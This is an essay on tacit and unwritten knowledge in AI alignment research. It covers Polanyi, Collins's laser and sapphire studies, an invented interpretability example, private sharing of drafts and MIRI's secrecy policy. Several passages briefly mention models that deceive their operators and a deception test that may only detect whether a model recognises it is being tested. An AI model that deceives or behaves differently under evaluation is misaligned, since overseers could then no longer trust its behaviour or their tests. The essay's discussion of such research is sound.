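# Tacit knowledge and unwritten context in AI alignment research

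## What is tacit knowledge, and how does it differ from knowledge nobody wrote down?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses but cannot fully put into words, such as how to keep a bicycle upright or how to judge which experiment is worth running. Unwritten knowledge is knowledge that someone could state in a sentence or a page, but nobody has, or nobody has put it where others can read it. People often call both "tacit". AI alignment research has plenty of both, and they accumulate for different reasons.

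Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend, and to find out when they don't. Some alignment researchers train models on human judgements of good and bad answers. Others try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, or build tests meant to catch a model that deceives its operators. A few work on theory without working with models. They work at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, in university groups, and in a few government bodies. Much of their debate takes place on two online forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum's *Tacit Knowledge* entry defines the term strictly, as knowledge that verbal or written instruction can't properly transmit, and gives the ability to assess a startup as an example. The scholars who made the idea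 famous used the term more loosely, and that difference affects what anyone can do about tacit knowledge.

### Polanyi's argument

The idea of tacit knowledge goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy. His 1960s book *The Tacit Dimension* starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His stock example is that a person can pick out a familiar face among a million others but usually can't say how.

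*The Logic of Tacit Inference* (Polanyi, 1966) argues that people rely on clues they aren't attending to. When someone watches their own finger move, it seems to keep a constant size because they also take in the surrounding scene and the tension of their eye muscles. If they look through a pinhole in a sheet of paper, which hides the surroundings, the finger appears to swell as it comes closer. Polanyi calls awareness of such clues subsidiary and awareness of the finger focal. In his view, skills work the same way. The performer attends *from* many small movements *to* the result, and a pianist who switches attention to the fingers can freeze. This would explain why people can't list some of what they know when asked, since they know it only by relying on it while attending to something else.

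Polanyi also cited an experiment in which the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when questioned, they could not identify those syllables. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for several years and then, by Polanyi's account, confirmed it in 1960.

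Polanyi's best example is the bicycle, because he writes down the rule that cyclists follow without knowing it. A cyclist who tips by an angle α must steer towards that side, along a curve whose radius r is proportional to v²/α, where v is the speed. A turn of radius r needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r, and for small angles this must match gα, the pull of gravity that is toppling the rider, so r ≈ v²/(gα). At 5 metres per second and a tilt of 3 degrees, the radius is about 49 metres. Nobody learns to ride by memorising this formula. Polanyi draws the sweeping conclusion from such cases that wholly explicit knowledge is "unthinkable", because a reader has to understand and apply any explicit rule, and does so tacitly. For example, a learner can memorise a driving manual but still has to find out what its words refer to in an actual car.

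Polanyi also applied the idea to how scientists find problems. Borrowing a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*, he argued that searching for a solution looks absurd, because someone who knows what to look for has no problem, and someone who doesn't can't expect to find anything. He used tacit knowing to resolve the puzzle. *Polanyi on the Meno Paradox* (1974) objects that it can be resolved without tacit knowing, and this seems right. A person who has lost a key knows what the key must do (open this door) without knowing where it is. Scientists may differ in their feel for fruitful problems, which is part of what people call research taste, but the *Meno* puzzle is weak evidence for this.

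The examples of the face, the syllables and the bicycle show that a person who has a skill often can't report what it consists of. They don't show that nobody could, and Polanyi may never have meant them to. Meek (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a review of a later book on the subject by the philosophers Neil Gascoigne and Tim Thornton, argues that on Polanyi's view people can often articulate what they know subsidiarily, but not while they are relying on it. This leaves open which of these things someone could write down.

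### Which kinds could someone write down?

Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied working scientists since the early 1970s, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). Relational tacit knowledge covers things people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is physical skill that people have but can't explain, like balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any one member, like the rules of a living language. Cycling through traffic takes both somatic knowledge, to balance, and collective knowledge, to sense what other road users expect.

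In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers of that book, Collins explains which of these kinds of knowledge could become explicit. Relational knowledge is tacit "for no deep reason". Someone may be keeping a secret, or may not have realised that you need telling. It can be made explicit a bit at a time. Somatic knowledge can also be made explicit in principle, since scientists can work out the mechanics. Collective knowledge can't, "as far as we can foresee", though he doesn't predict that it never will be. His example is a master baker. Machines can take over much of the work, but not the judgement of how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to a community.

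Collins treats cycling, a case of somatic knowledge, as a little less tacit because a robot with fast reactions might ride by Polanyi's formula. Thornton, in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, objects that this confuses the task with the knowledge, since whether a robot can follow the equation makes no difference to how a human rider knows how to ride. Thornton's point matters more for anyone who hopes to learn from documents, because a person who reads the rule of balance will still fall off. Of the three kinds, only relational knowledge comes close to being passed on by writing it down, and it overlaps almost entirely with unwritten knowledge as defined above.

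### The laser nobody built from a paper

Collins's evidence began with *The TEA Set* (1974), which traced how British physicists learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that runs at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had got one working in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

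In the summer of 1971 Collins located seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to, by asking each one for the names of others. To check for any he had missed, he sent a questionnaire to every physics department in the country, went through research grant applications and searched for papers that cited the original work. None of these turned up another laboratory. He interviewed the builders, toured their apparatus, and later interviewed at the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Studies of research skill rarely have a plain test of success, but this one did, because a working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke.

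Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build a TEA laser from written sources alone, including preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded learned through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between groups, and one visit was often not enough. Every laboratory that passed the skill on had a working laser of its own. Collins heard of two cases in which people tried to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. They failed both times.

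Some of the reasons for this had nothing to do with knowledge that can't be put into words. Several physicists were deliberately withholding information. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contains enough to show that you have done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Other physicists answered every question a visitor asked but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed.

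Other gaps arose because the people who had the laser didn't understand it. One source laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A British group found the machining impossible. Another British group had roughed out the shapes with templates and a file, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both versions worked well. Collins described another gap in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). The lead from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, because a long one had too much inductance (resistance to a change in current) for the laser to fire. Builders working from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead too long, while those who had seen a working laser copied its awkward metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode.

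Thornton doubts that the short lead was knowledge in the early days. The builders who got it right were copying a shape, and nobody knew that the lead mattered, so nobody could have told others that it did. That seems correct, and it applies to any field whose members build on each other's equipment or code, because a copy can include a crucial detail that no one involved has noticed.

Collins himself called his set of laboratories untypical, since the field was too new for any of the builders to have learned its craft as students, and he did not claim that building from print was impossible. A larger problem is that the study hardly tests good documentation against personal contact, because good documentation barely existed. In 1974 he judged that the early articles were claims to priority and little else, though in 2021 he recalled that the journals had contained very good information.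 He did mention one unusually thorough later article, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the people who wrote it to check that the tolerances were right. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge* he concedes that a lot of what the laser builders lacked was relational, so the most famous demonstration of tacit knowledge in science is in good part a demonstration of unwritten knowledge.

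### Sapphire, and five ways to fail to pass something on

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001), the second study, separates the causes more finely. It examines measurements of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which is high when a material's vibrations die away slowly. Physicists searching for gravitational waves want mirrors with a very high Q. Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had been reporting values of up to 400 million for sapphire for about twenty years. Until the summer of 1999, nobody elsewhere had got above roughly 50 million, though groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried.

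Collins interviewed and observed the Glasgow group. In the summer of 1998, some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high Q. Checkhov left a crystal behind, and the group tried twenty different suspensions over three weeks but never measured a Q above about 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and reported that the crystal wasn't as good as he had said. They still believed him because they had watched him work. He returned in 1999 with a different crystal, and after another week of work they measured a Q above 100 million. One of the Glasgow physicists later repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian present.

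The Glasgow group learned, among other things, to be more patient. Almost every error in this experiment makes Q look lower than it is, so identical readings may just mean that the same energy leak is present each time. The group used to accept a figure after a morning of consistent readings, whereas Checkhov would keep making tiny changes for days. He also pumped the vacuum chamber for half as long on exploratory runs, hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and used fine silk where Glasgow had used steel piano wire. He greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow physicists adopted the ear method, but only some of them had suitable skin for it.

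Collins defines tacit knowledge here as what scientists can pass on by personal contact but which "cannot be, or have not been" set out in formulas, diagrams or words. That "or" joins two very different situations, and his list of five kinds pulls them apart again:

- Concealed knowledge is what the expert prefers not to reveal, or what a journal has no room for.
- Mismatched salience arises when a new experiment has an indefinite number of variables and the two sides watch different ones. The expert doesn't realise what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask.
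- Ostensive knowledge is what pointing or demonstrating conveys and words, diagrams and photographs don't, such as how much grease is enough.
- Unrecognised knowledge is a habit that matters without the expert realising it. A visitor can pick it up without either of them noticing.
- Uncognised knowledge is ability of the sort that lets people speak their native language grammatically without knowing how they do it.

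Pumping times and thread length fell under concealment or mismatched salience. Knowledge of the care the clamp needed was ostensive, and knowledge about the grease fit three of the kinds. Collins found no case of uncognised knowledge passing between Moscow and Glasgow, since both groups had grown up in the same scientific culture.

Two details complicate the usual conclusion that replication requires a visit. First, an Australian group briefly reported its own replication in July 1999, using tungsten wire, so an exchange of visits was not the only way to succeed. Second, some of the secrets were in print. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues mentions pork fat at the points where the fibre touches the crystal, and includes a diagram with a very short thread. Readers could easily have taken the diagram as a mere sketch, and nothing on the page showed how much the thread's length mattered.

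### A newcomer trains a sparse autoencoder

An invented but ordinary example shows how the five kinds apply to alignment. A newcomer reads a paper in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. The paper describes a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a few active, hopefully interpretable, features. Its encoder turns a vector of activity x into a long list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and its decoder reconstructs an approximation x̂ from f. Training minimises |x − x̂|² + λΣf, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty λ on the total strength of the features. The newcomer implements these equations, but half the features never activate on any input, and the rest seem uninterpretable.

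Part of the problem is concealed knowledge. The paper leaves out how the researchers rescaled the activity before training and how they lowered the learning rate over time, either because space was short or because the company prefers to keep these details secret. A longer appendix would fix this completely, if the company allowed one.

Mismatched salience is harder to fix. Suppose the writers always shuffle activity from thousands of documents together before each training step and discard the first position in every text, where the activity is abnormally large. They have done this for so long that they no longer notice it is a choice. Describing it in an appendix would help, but they won't think to do so until they see somebody get it wrong. Spending ten minutes looking at the newcomer's training curves would probably help more than adding ten pages to the paper.

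The newcomer then has to decide whether a feature means anything by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Any written criterion for distinguishing a clean feature from one that only looks clean on its top twenty examples will be vague. Telling them apart takes ostensive knowledge, close to what Polanyi's medical students acquired over weeks of looking at X-rays of lungs. Newcomers could learn part of it from a large gallery of features with an expert's verdict on each, and more by practicing alongside someone experienced.

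Suppose also that the group's code contains an old line that starts the decoder's weights as a mirror image of the encoder's. Somebody copied it from an earlier project, and nobody has ever tested removing it, but it keeps the features alive. No appendix, however long and honest, can include this unrecognised knowledge. Releasing the code would still pass on the line, just as copying the metal frame passed on the short lead. Software has an advantage over lasers here because a program can be copied exactly.

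The newcomer needs uncognised knowledge to write up the results. Interpretability researchers share a sense of what counts as explaining a feature and when a one-line label is good enough. They absorbed it by reading, arguing and having their labels criticised. In Collins's later terms, this is collective tacit knowledge, and the newcomer can acquire it only in the same way.

### When "tacit" is an excuse

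A sceptic could object that calling the knowledge on this list "tacit" excues people who were too lazy to write it down, since much of what the newcomer lacked was a few lines of settings. Nintil, a blog on science and technology, makes a similar objection. It separates tacit knowledge from private explicit knowledge, which anyone could absorb without effort once its holder published it. Its example is a gene-therapy paper on mice that says the control animals ate a normal diet but doesn't say which one. The missing detail is the name of a standard feed. Nintil complains that writers on tacit knowledge are so impressed by their subject that "hard is made to seem impossible", and so they propose no remedies.

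The complaint is fair for concealed knowledge, and Collins more or less grants it when he says that the category holds little philosophical interest because the obstacle is logistics or a decision to hide something. It is partly fair for mismatched salience. But it assumes that the person who should have written the thing down knew it, and sometimes nobody did. Nintil's own best case is Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons. When American engineers tried to remake it decades after it was last produced, they had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but they still needed years and millions of dollars. An impurity turned out to be essential, and no one on the first team knew about it, so better records of what that team thought important would not have helped.

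Writing more is also useful only up to a point. If a new experiment has indefinitely many variables, a document that covered them all would bury the reader, who couldn't tell which lines mattered. The detail about pork fat, for example, was in the book. Commoncog, a blog on expertise, expects some relational knowledge to stay tacit forever. That is more pessimistic than Collins, who thinks it can be made explicit piece by piece, but the two views are compatible because there may always be more pieces.

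Collins suggests that experimenters simply report how hard the work was. In his sample entry, a first success took 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, while a new sample now takes around 7 two-hour runs. Readers can't acquire the skill from such figures, but they can tell whether ten failures are normal or a reason to doubt the paper. The Glasgow group needed a visiting Russian to find that out. Collins saw etiquette as the obstacle, because admitting to 165 runs looks like weakness.

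It makes sense to call knowledge tacit only after someone has asked the person who has it a specific question and that person has tried to answer. If the answer comes easily, the knowledge was just unwritten, and the remedy is to supply whatever was missing, whether that was time to write, permission to publish, a reason to bother, or a reader who asks. If the answer is "I'd have to see it", more documentation is mostly wasted effort, and the learner needs practice with correction. Some knowledge falls between these two cases. As Meek reports their view, Gascoigne and Thornton hold that a practitioner can articulate tacit knowledge completely by demonstrating it in context (do this, here, now), even though no general rule captures it. If so, a learner might pick up things from a recording of an expert debugging a failed training run that no manual could convey. Nintil proposes a similar approach,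 large libraries of worked examples with their context, as a hypothesis that needs testing.

A group that mistakes unrecorded settings for tacit skill will make people serve apprenticeships to learn what a single page could tell them. A group that makes the opposite mistake will write manuals that don't help their readers. The person with the failed run will find it hard to tell which kind of knowledge is missing because, as Collins points out, the different kinds look and feel the same to someone who lacks them, and they usually occur together.

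## Why does so much stay in conversations and private documents?

Companies and institutes keep some alignment research secret on purpose, but much else goes unwritten unintentionally. A researcher gets a result, tells the few people who need to know, and starts the next experiment without writing it up. No one has measured how much of the field's knowledge is only in private documents. The evidence is testimony from people who share work this way, and it probably over-represents those who were annoyed enough by the problem to write about it.

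### Nobody had time to write the paper

David Krueger, who teaches machine learning at the University of Montreal, has urged alignment researchers outside academia to write proper papers. In *Publish or perish* (2023), he condensed a few of these conversations into one exchange. The researchers first said they could just talk to each other, since everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Krueger answered that strangers might have useful expertise. They agreed, but said they didn't know how to write machine learning papers. When he suggested learning, or hiring someone who knew how, they said they were all too busy and nobody wanted to.

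Krueger called this a stylised account, and he was arguing for a position, so the real answers may have been better. But the remark about already having the right colleagues seems the most important, because it would apply even if writing were easy. Relying on those colleagues also makes it hard to notice what a stranger lacks, because people who share your context never ask the question that would show you. Collins found this problem, which he called mismatched salience, among the sapphire physicists.

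A commenter on Krueger's post described publication as a public good, meaning that most of the benefit goes to people other than the writer. A write-up can therefore be worth the time for the field but not for the writer. Suppose it takes 100 hours, brings the writer feedback and credit worth 20 hours, and saves 40 readers 5 hours each. The field gains 120 hours overall, but the writer loses 80, so a busy writer doesn't write it.

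Another commenter, who had worked on alignment full time for two years without writing a peer-reviewed paper about it, thought that Krueger underestimated c. He argued that for some projects, aiming for a machine learning conference would halve the research that gets done, and that the damage is worse if it changes which project people choose. His work drew on neuroscience, and he believed that far more neuroscientists knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Researchers had sometimes told him that he might be the first person, apart from collaborators and referees, to read their journal papers closely. This is a decent case against peer review but not against writing, since he favoured blog posts for technical detail as well as for a wide audience.

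Krueger also suggested, more cynically, that not publishing puts a moat around a research area, because anyone who wants to enter it has to talk to the people already working in it. He later explained that he was describing the effect of people's behaviour, not accusing them of intending it. Several commenters replied that forum posts are free and easier to read than papers, which is true but doesn't address anything that was never posted.

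Many ideas stay in conversations and private documents partly because they fit no publication venue. According to *An Alignment Journal* (2026), a plan for a new journal, traditional journals are slow and often lack expertise in the alignment literature, machine learning conferences over-emphasise short-term capability gains, and workshop papers don't count as formal publications. Online forums are fast, but only the most popular work reliably gets deep expert review. A hunch with two supporting experiments and one exception would do badly in all of these venues except a forum.

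Yet many researchers avoid the forums too. In *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, the independent researcher Wei Dai wrote that the vast majority of alignment researchers at a research retreat posted and commented on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum either not at all or much less than he would have liked. He didn't get a chance to ask them why, but he guessed that they were put off by criticism that feels harsh, downvotes, and getting fewer upvotes than they thought they deserved. One researcher who replied to him gave two other reasons. The forums' readers started from assumptions about AI that this researcher didn't share, and writing comments took far more effort than talking. The researcher and a colleague had once moved an argument from public comments to private messages, where they reached a shared understanding about five times faster by the researcher's estimate. Other people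 following the argument didn't see how it was resolved.

Forum writing also gets little recognition as work. In *Forum participation as a research strategy*, Dai wrote that his best ideas had come from mailing lists and forums, but that he was embarrassed to tell people what he did all day because commenting on other people's posts doesn't look like research.

### If there are only two years left

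Writing ideas up can seem less urgent to people who expect advanced AI soon. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the Alignment Research Center, described this attitude in *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer. Someone who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to take off within two years, he said, might think, "We need to be kicking into action. We can't be standing around writing." He didn't say that he agreed.

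If you expect to have little time left, formal publication takes up a large share of it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. That is an eighth of your time if you expect to have 24 months left, but about one per cent if you expect to have twenty years. This only counts against slow publication, though. A rough post takes a day or two, and it can keep other people, who are also short of time, from repeating your mistakes. One commenter on *Publish or perish* saw short timelines as a reason to share research now, writing that the plan had always been to do the research first and tell the world when the time was right, and "now we are out of time so the time is right".

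### From lunch to a post

In an invented example whose steps are all ordinary, a researcher suspects that a well-known test for deception in language models actually measures whether the model recognises the test. She mentions this at lunch, and a colleague says he saw the same thing in the spring, but it went away when he reworded the instructions. The two-minute exchange may save her a month of work, but neither of them writes it down. A year later, both will remember the conclusion better than the wording of the instructions that led to it.

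A researcher shares a four-page document with eight people, who leave forty comments in the margin. One reader points out that her main result depends on a single model, and another links to an unpublished run that contradicts it. She cuts two claims, softens a third and marks the comments as resolved, which hides them. The draft is much better, but later readers can't see which claims she dropped or what was wrong with them, so the next person with the same idea will have to find the mistake again.

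Someone then shares the draft in an invitation-only chat, and it comes up at a weekend retreat, where people hear that "the deception test doesn't work". By then the claim no longer mentions that the finding applied to one model and one set of instructions. People who repeat it have no text to show anyone who doubts it.

A researcher with a draft might publish it, or she might drop it because a new model comes out that week. If she drops it, other people can't tell whether the idea was wrong or she was just busy, and drafts are abandoned for both reasons. Those abandoned because of a fatal flaw would often be the most useful to others, but the people who wrote them have the least reason to finish them.

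Outsiders rarely see what happens to comments on a draft, because commenters rarely release them. One critic did publish his comments on a draft by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. He thought that Altman had responded by deleting text and rewording sentences to make the post compatible with more people's views, but hadn't engaged with the arguments enough to shift on the disagreements that mattered. The critic suspected that he had phrased his objections too mildly, so he added blunter versions.

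Whether an idea gets any comments depends on whom its author knows. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" with people he already knows, since he can message them, while a stranger first needs vetting. Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, unlike a private chat, but membership requires "significant trust" from existing members. Its moderators suggest earning this trust by posting a lot of very good alignment content on LessWrong, and they say that working on alignment professionally is not sufficient. This keeps the quality of discussion up, but people have to write well in public before they can join the group whose members would be their most useful readers. One LessWrong user complained that this signals two classes of people, the officially approved experts and everyone else.

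### What Wei Dai saw in the governance documents

Private documents can also hide a disagreement between two groups who think they are working on the same problem. A source told Dai that people working on AI governance were discussing a fair amount of strategy in private. Some worried that the ideas could do harm if they spread, but often the discussions just took a long time to turn into a paper or a book. Someone later let him read a sample.

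All the documents he saw seemed to be based on the assumption that a reasonable investment in technical safety would produce an AGI that was both safe and competitive. The main problem would then be to stop developers from underinvesting in safety to get ahead. Meanwhile, technical researchers were openly discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough, in which case governments would at some point have to coordinate to slow, limit or stop the development or use of more capable AI. These two views call for quite different policies. If the governance researchers were wrong about the technical side, they were designing policies to encourage safety investments that could not make AGI development safe.

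Dai said his sample was small but thought it at least somewhat representative, and he asked others whether his impression was correct. One person replied that it fitted governance researchers who weren't closely involved in technical work, except the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Another participant, who placed himself about midway between Dai and the typical governance researcher, put the chance of transformative general AI within twenty years at about 10 per cent, and the chance of the extreme cooperation Dai had in mind at about 5 per cent. He was glad for some governance researchers to keep working on less extreme solutions. So some of them may have known the pessimistic view and decided to plan for more likely cases, while others may never have heard it. A published paper would have had to state the assumption and probably defend it, so readers could have checked which explanation was right.

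The technical researchers weren't saying everything in public either. Dai knew of at least one person who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think that safe, competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach wouldn't achieve it. Someone else had told him privately that they had little idea how their research would ever contribute to safe, competitive AI, and as far as he knew they had never written this publicly. He suggested a private forum where people could discuss such doubts frankly. Another participant in the thread had very different impressions from Dai's but set the disagreement aside, because resolving it would have required discussing particular people.

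### Candour and its price

People speak more freely in private. The founders of the new journal chose confidential review because they think public review makes authors and reviewers less honest and more combative, and because junior reviewers may fear reprisals. A private draft also lets an author drop a bad argument before becoming known for it, which matters because people tend to keep defending positions they have defended in public.

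Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied AI risk since the early 2000s, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum for having more of these discussions in public. He had published a post calling on Anthropic and DeepMind to announce their alignment plans, and a commenter asked why he hadn't shown both organisations a draft. Bensinger didn't object to sharing drafts, but he didn't want it to become a requirement. He worried about information ending up "all bottled up in a few brains on a private email thread", and thought it was often better for people to make mistakes in public and let others correct them in the comments. He admitted that people can be more candid in private, but said that private conversations scale much worse. Another participant, who had interviewed many forum writers over the years, said that expecting people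 to clear posts with the organisations they discuss had doubled or tripled the effort of writing them, and had already stopped people from saying important things.

Bensinger's critic in the thread answered part of this well by pointing out that readers take MIRI seriously whatever it writes, so public mistakes would hurt Bensinger less than they would hurt an unknown researcher. A flawed criticism from a famous group may even silence less established people who disagree with it. The critic also denied that rough thinking is more honest than polished work, arguing that first impressions and overlooked pitfalls do the most harm on uncertain questions. Bensinger replied that newcomers copy what established people do. Neither had evidence about how newcomers react.

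In the post that started the argument, Bensinger reported his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan at all, not even a secret one. A commenter said they would be very surprised if either organisation had done very little strategic thinking, but less surprised if neither had a clearly written document. The exchange illustrates a problem with private knowledge, since outsiders could not tell whether the organisations had no plan or had not written one down.

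Keeping work private probably also leads to duplicated research, though there is less evidence for this. Transformer reports complaints from researchers in natural language processing that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability keep reinventing existing methods. In those cases, the older work had been published but the newcomers hadn't engaged with it, so more publishing wouldn't have solved the problem. When earlier work exists only in private drafts, even diligent newcomers may repeat it because they can't read it.

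The arguments for privacy apply mostly to the few weeks when a draft is changing. Most of the loss happens afterwards, when nobody releases the resolved comments or a paragraph on why the project stopped. Researchers rarely publish a short record of the main objections at the end, though it would take an hour or two and could prevent much of the loss while keeping the drafts private.

### A shared library that nobody wanted to run

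*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 proposal by an independent researcher, suggests replacing the informal sharing of Google Docs with a proper system. It opens with three hypothetical researchers. The first has found a training trick that might help alignment but would certainly speed up AI development, and has no trusted contacts to tell. The second wants to know whether anyone has already tried a project that touches on capabilities, but is afraid to ask in public. The third works at a large company that accidentally found something relevant to alignment. The company won't pursue or publish the finding because it doesn't help the product, yet managers treat releasing it as a risk.

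The proposed system would have made it easy to submit anything from a question to a full paper with code. But readers would have needed explicit approval, with stricter approval for more sensitive material, and would have had to sign contracts binding them to secrecy. Since most contributors couldn't have searched the collection, a few trusted people with wide access would have had to monitor submissions and tell contributors about related work.

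The researcher then put the idea to about a dozen people in the field. They thought it might be useful if it became widely used, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had, and none was enthusiastic about doing the coordination. The researcher also came to expect that employees of large organisations would share nothing there that they wouldn't publish openly. A commenter proposed a simpler design, a single shared workspace without graded access, and couldn't imagine it going unused, because at least three people had been frustrated enough to write posts about the problem.

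Twelve lukewarm answers are weak evidence about a whole field, but they fit the comparison of b and c. The people the researcher asked probably had contacts already, so they needed the library least. They would probably have done most of the work of running it, while the benefit would have gone to people without contacts.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

The team that built the Alignment Forum once said that two decades earlier it might have worked on a conference or a journal, but that the internet had made a forum a better use of its effort. In 2026 another group decided that the field needed a journal. The Alignment Journal has eight senior editors, mostly from universities and research nonprofits, and philanthropic funds paid for its first year. MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that anyone could now submit. On that date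 the journal's homepage listed no published papers and four manuscripts under review, each still lacking at least one reviewer.

The journal relies mainly on paying reviewers. *An Alignment Journal* proposed a starting rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 extra for each week before a four-week deadline. A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week early, and $1,200 for an excellent one delivered two weeks early. Writing a public summary of the paper's strengths, weaknesses and likely readers would add $300. The founders compare this with the $50,000 to $200,000 that a typical American research paper costs to produce.

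The summary would save part of what is lost when an author resolves the comments on a draft. The founders tried it at a 2025 conference and found very few quarrels between authors and reviewers, though they had expected them. But the journal only publishes summaries of papers it accepts, and authors who find the wording unacceptable may withdraw. The objections that keep a paper from being published, which other researchers would most like to know, stay private unless a reviewer chooses to post them.

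The Alignment Journal offers authors credit through a citable publication, with a respected board and reviewers who know the subject. That might have persuaded some of the people Krueger talked to. It doesn't give them time or teach them to write papers, although the founders plan to let authors use language models freely, which should make the writing easier. Much of what this section has described also falls outside the journal's scope. According to *The Alignment Journal: Organization, Personnel, and Scope*, a paper's claims should still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. Editors will reject without review interpretability papers that report what someone found in a model but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. They welcome negative results, including attempts at formalisation that failed for a reason the author can state. With few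 exceptions, though, submissions must already be on a public preprint server, so authors have to write and release a paper before the journal can offer them anything.

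## What happens when alignment research is kept secret on purpose?

In November 2018 MIRI adopted a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default" (MIRI, 2018) and stopped publishing most of its work. Results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit for safety. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to do this. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because the field would learn the consequences. The field has since learned a little about them, mostly from people who worked at MIRI.

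### MIRI's reasons

MIRI had started a new line of research in 2017, aimed at what its executive director, Nate Soares, called deconfusion, which means becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which he thought had confused even the best mathematicians of 1700. The new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent, which trains today's neural networks through many small corrections. MIRI hoped an AI built differently would be easier to understand and direct.

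MIRI gave five reasons for keeping this work private:

- It was in a hurry to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe that humanity would never recover from.
- It doubted that half-confused thoughts were much use to others. Most physicists could skip Michael Faraday's laboratory notes and wait for James Clerk Maxwell to turn them into equations.
- Its researchers expected to progress faster if they didn't have to write explanations or defend their hunches to a wide audience.
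- They worried that their insights might help someone build more powerful AI, and they thought more freely when they could stop worrying about this.
- Even when a worry turned out to be silly, they could share the idea with colleagues first and examine the worry later, before anything went outside.

Only the last two concern dangerous information. The others are much like the ordinary reasons people leave drafts unpublished, except that they have been made into a rule.

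MIRI couldn't tell whether a successful theory of alignment would be dangerous to publish, and thought it might take years to find out. The theory might resemble interval arithmetic, which calculates with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number to show how large an error can be. Interval arithmetic doesn't make computers any faster, so its inventor could safely tell everyone about it. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which looks harmless because nobody can classify pictures with it alone, but which was central to how people discovered machine learning. MIRI conceded that the danger would be smaller if ordinary deep learning was already close to human-level AI, because a new theory would then have no time to influence how people built it. But its staff disagreed about how close deep learning was.

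Researchers, including Soares, reported that they brainstormed more freely at retreats and in rooms where everyone knew that nothing could be shared without a long and irritating approval process. These researchers favoured the policy, and MIRI didn't compare what the open and closed sessions produced. Still, the effect is plausible, because many people find it harder to think aloud in front of an audience.

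MIRI said it expected secrecy to make it harder to attract and judge new researchers, help people elsewhere with timely insights, get feedback from visitors and remote scholars, and raise money from donors who could no longer see the work. It also expected keeping secrets to take effort and use up goodwill. MIRI planned to offset some of the damage to recruitment and wasn't very worried about failing to help outsiders, but it expected to suffer the other drawbacks in full.

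### "Largely failed"

Two years later, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares saying the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope left to keep it as their main effort. Soares didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to different experiments.

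By then the public knew the general themes of the 2017 research, that much of its code was in Haskell (a programming language popular with mathematicians), and that its leaders had lost hope in it. The December 2020 update lists no technical account of what the 2017 projects tried. It does list a good deal of published research, including Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a new way to model an agent and its surroundings, and infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel about reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. But this work came from programmes that ran alongside the 2017 projects, and MIRI warned that its public work was unrepresentative of the whole. In 2018 Soares had mentioned stumbling on a solution to an older MIRI problem while working on the new research, and he promised a paper on it "soon. Or, at least, eventually".

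This matters most for Soares's three possible explanations. If the theory was wrong, other people should avoid it, but if MIRI pursued it badly, somebody else might do better. A reader of the update can't tell which is true. Soares couldn't either, but an outsider with access to the work might have had an opinion.

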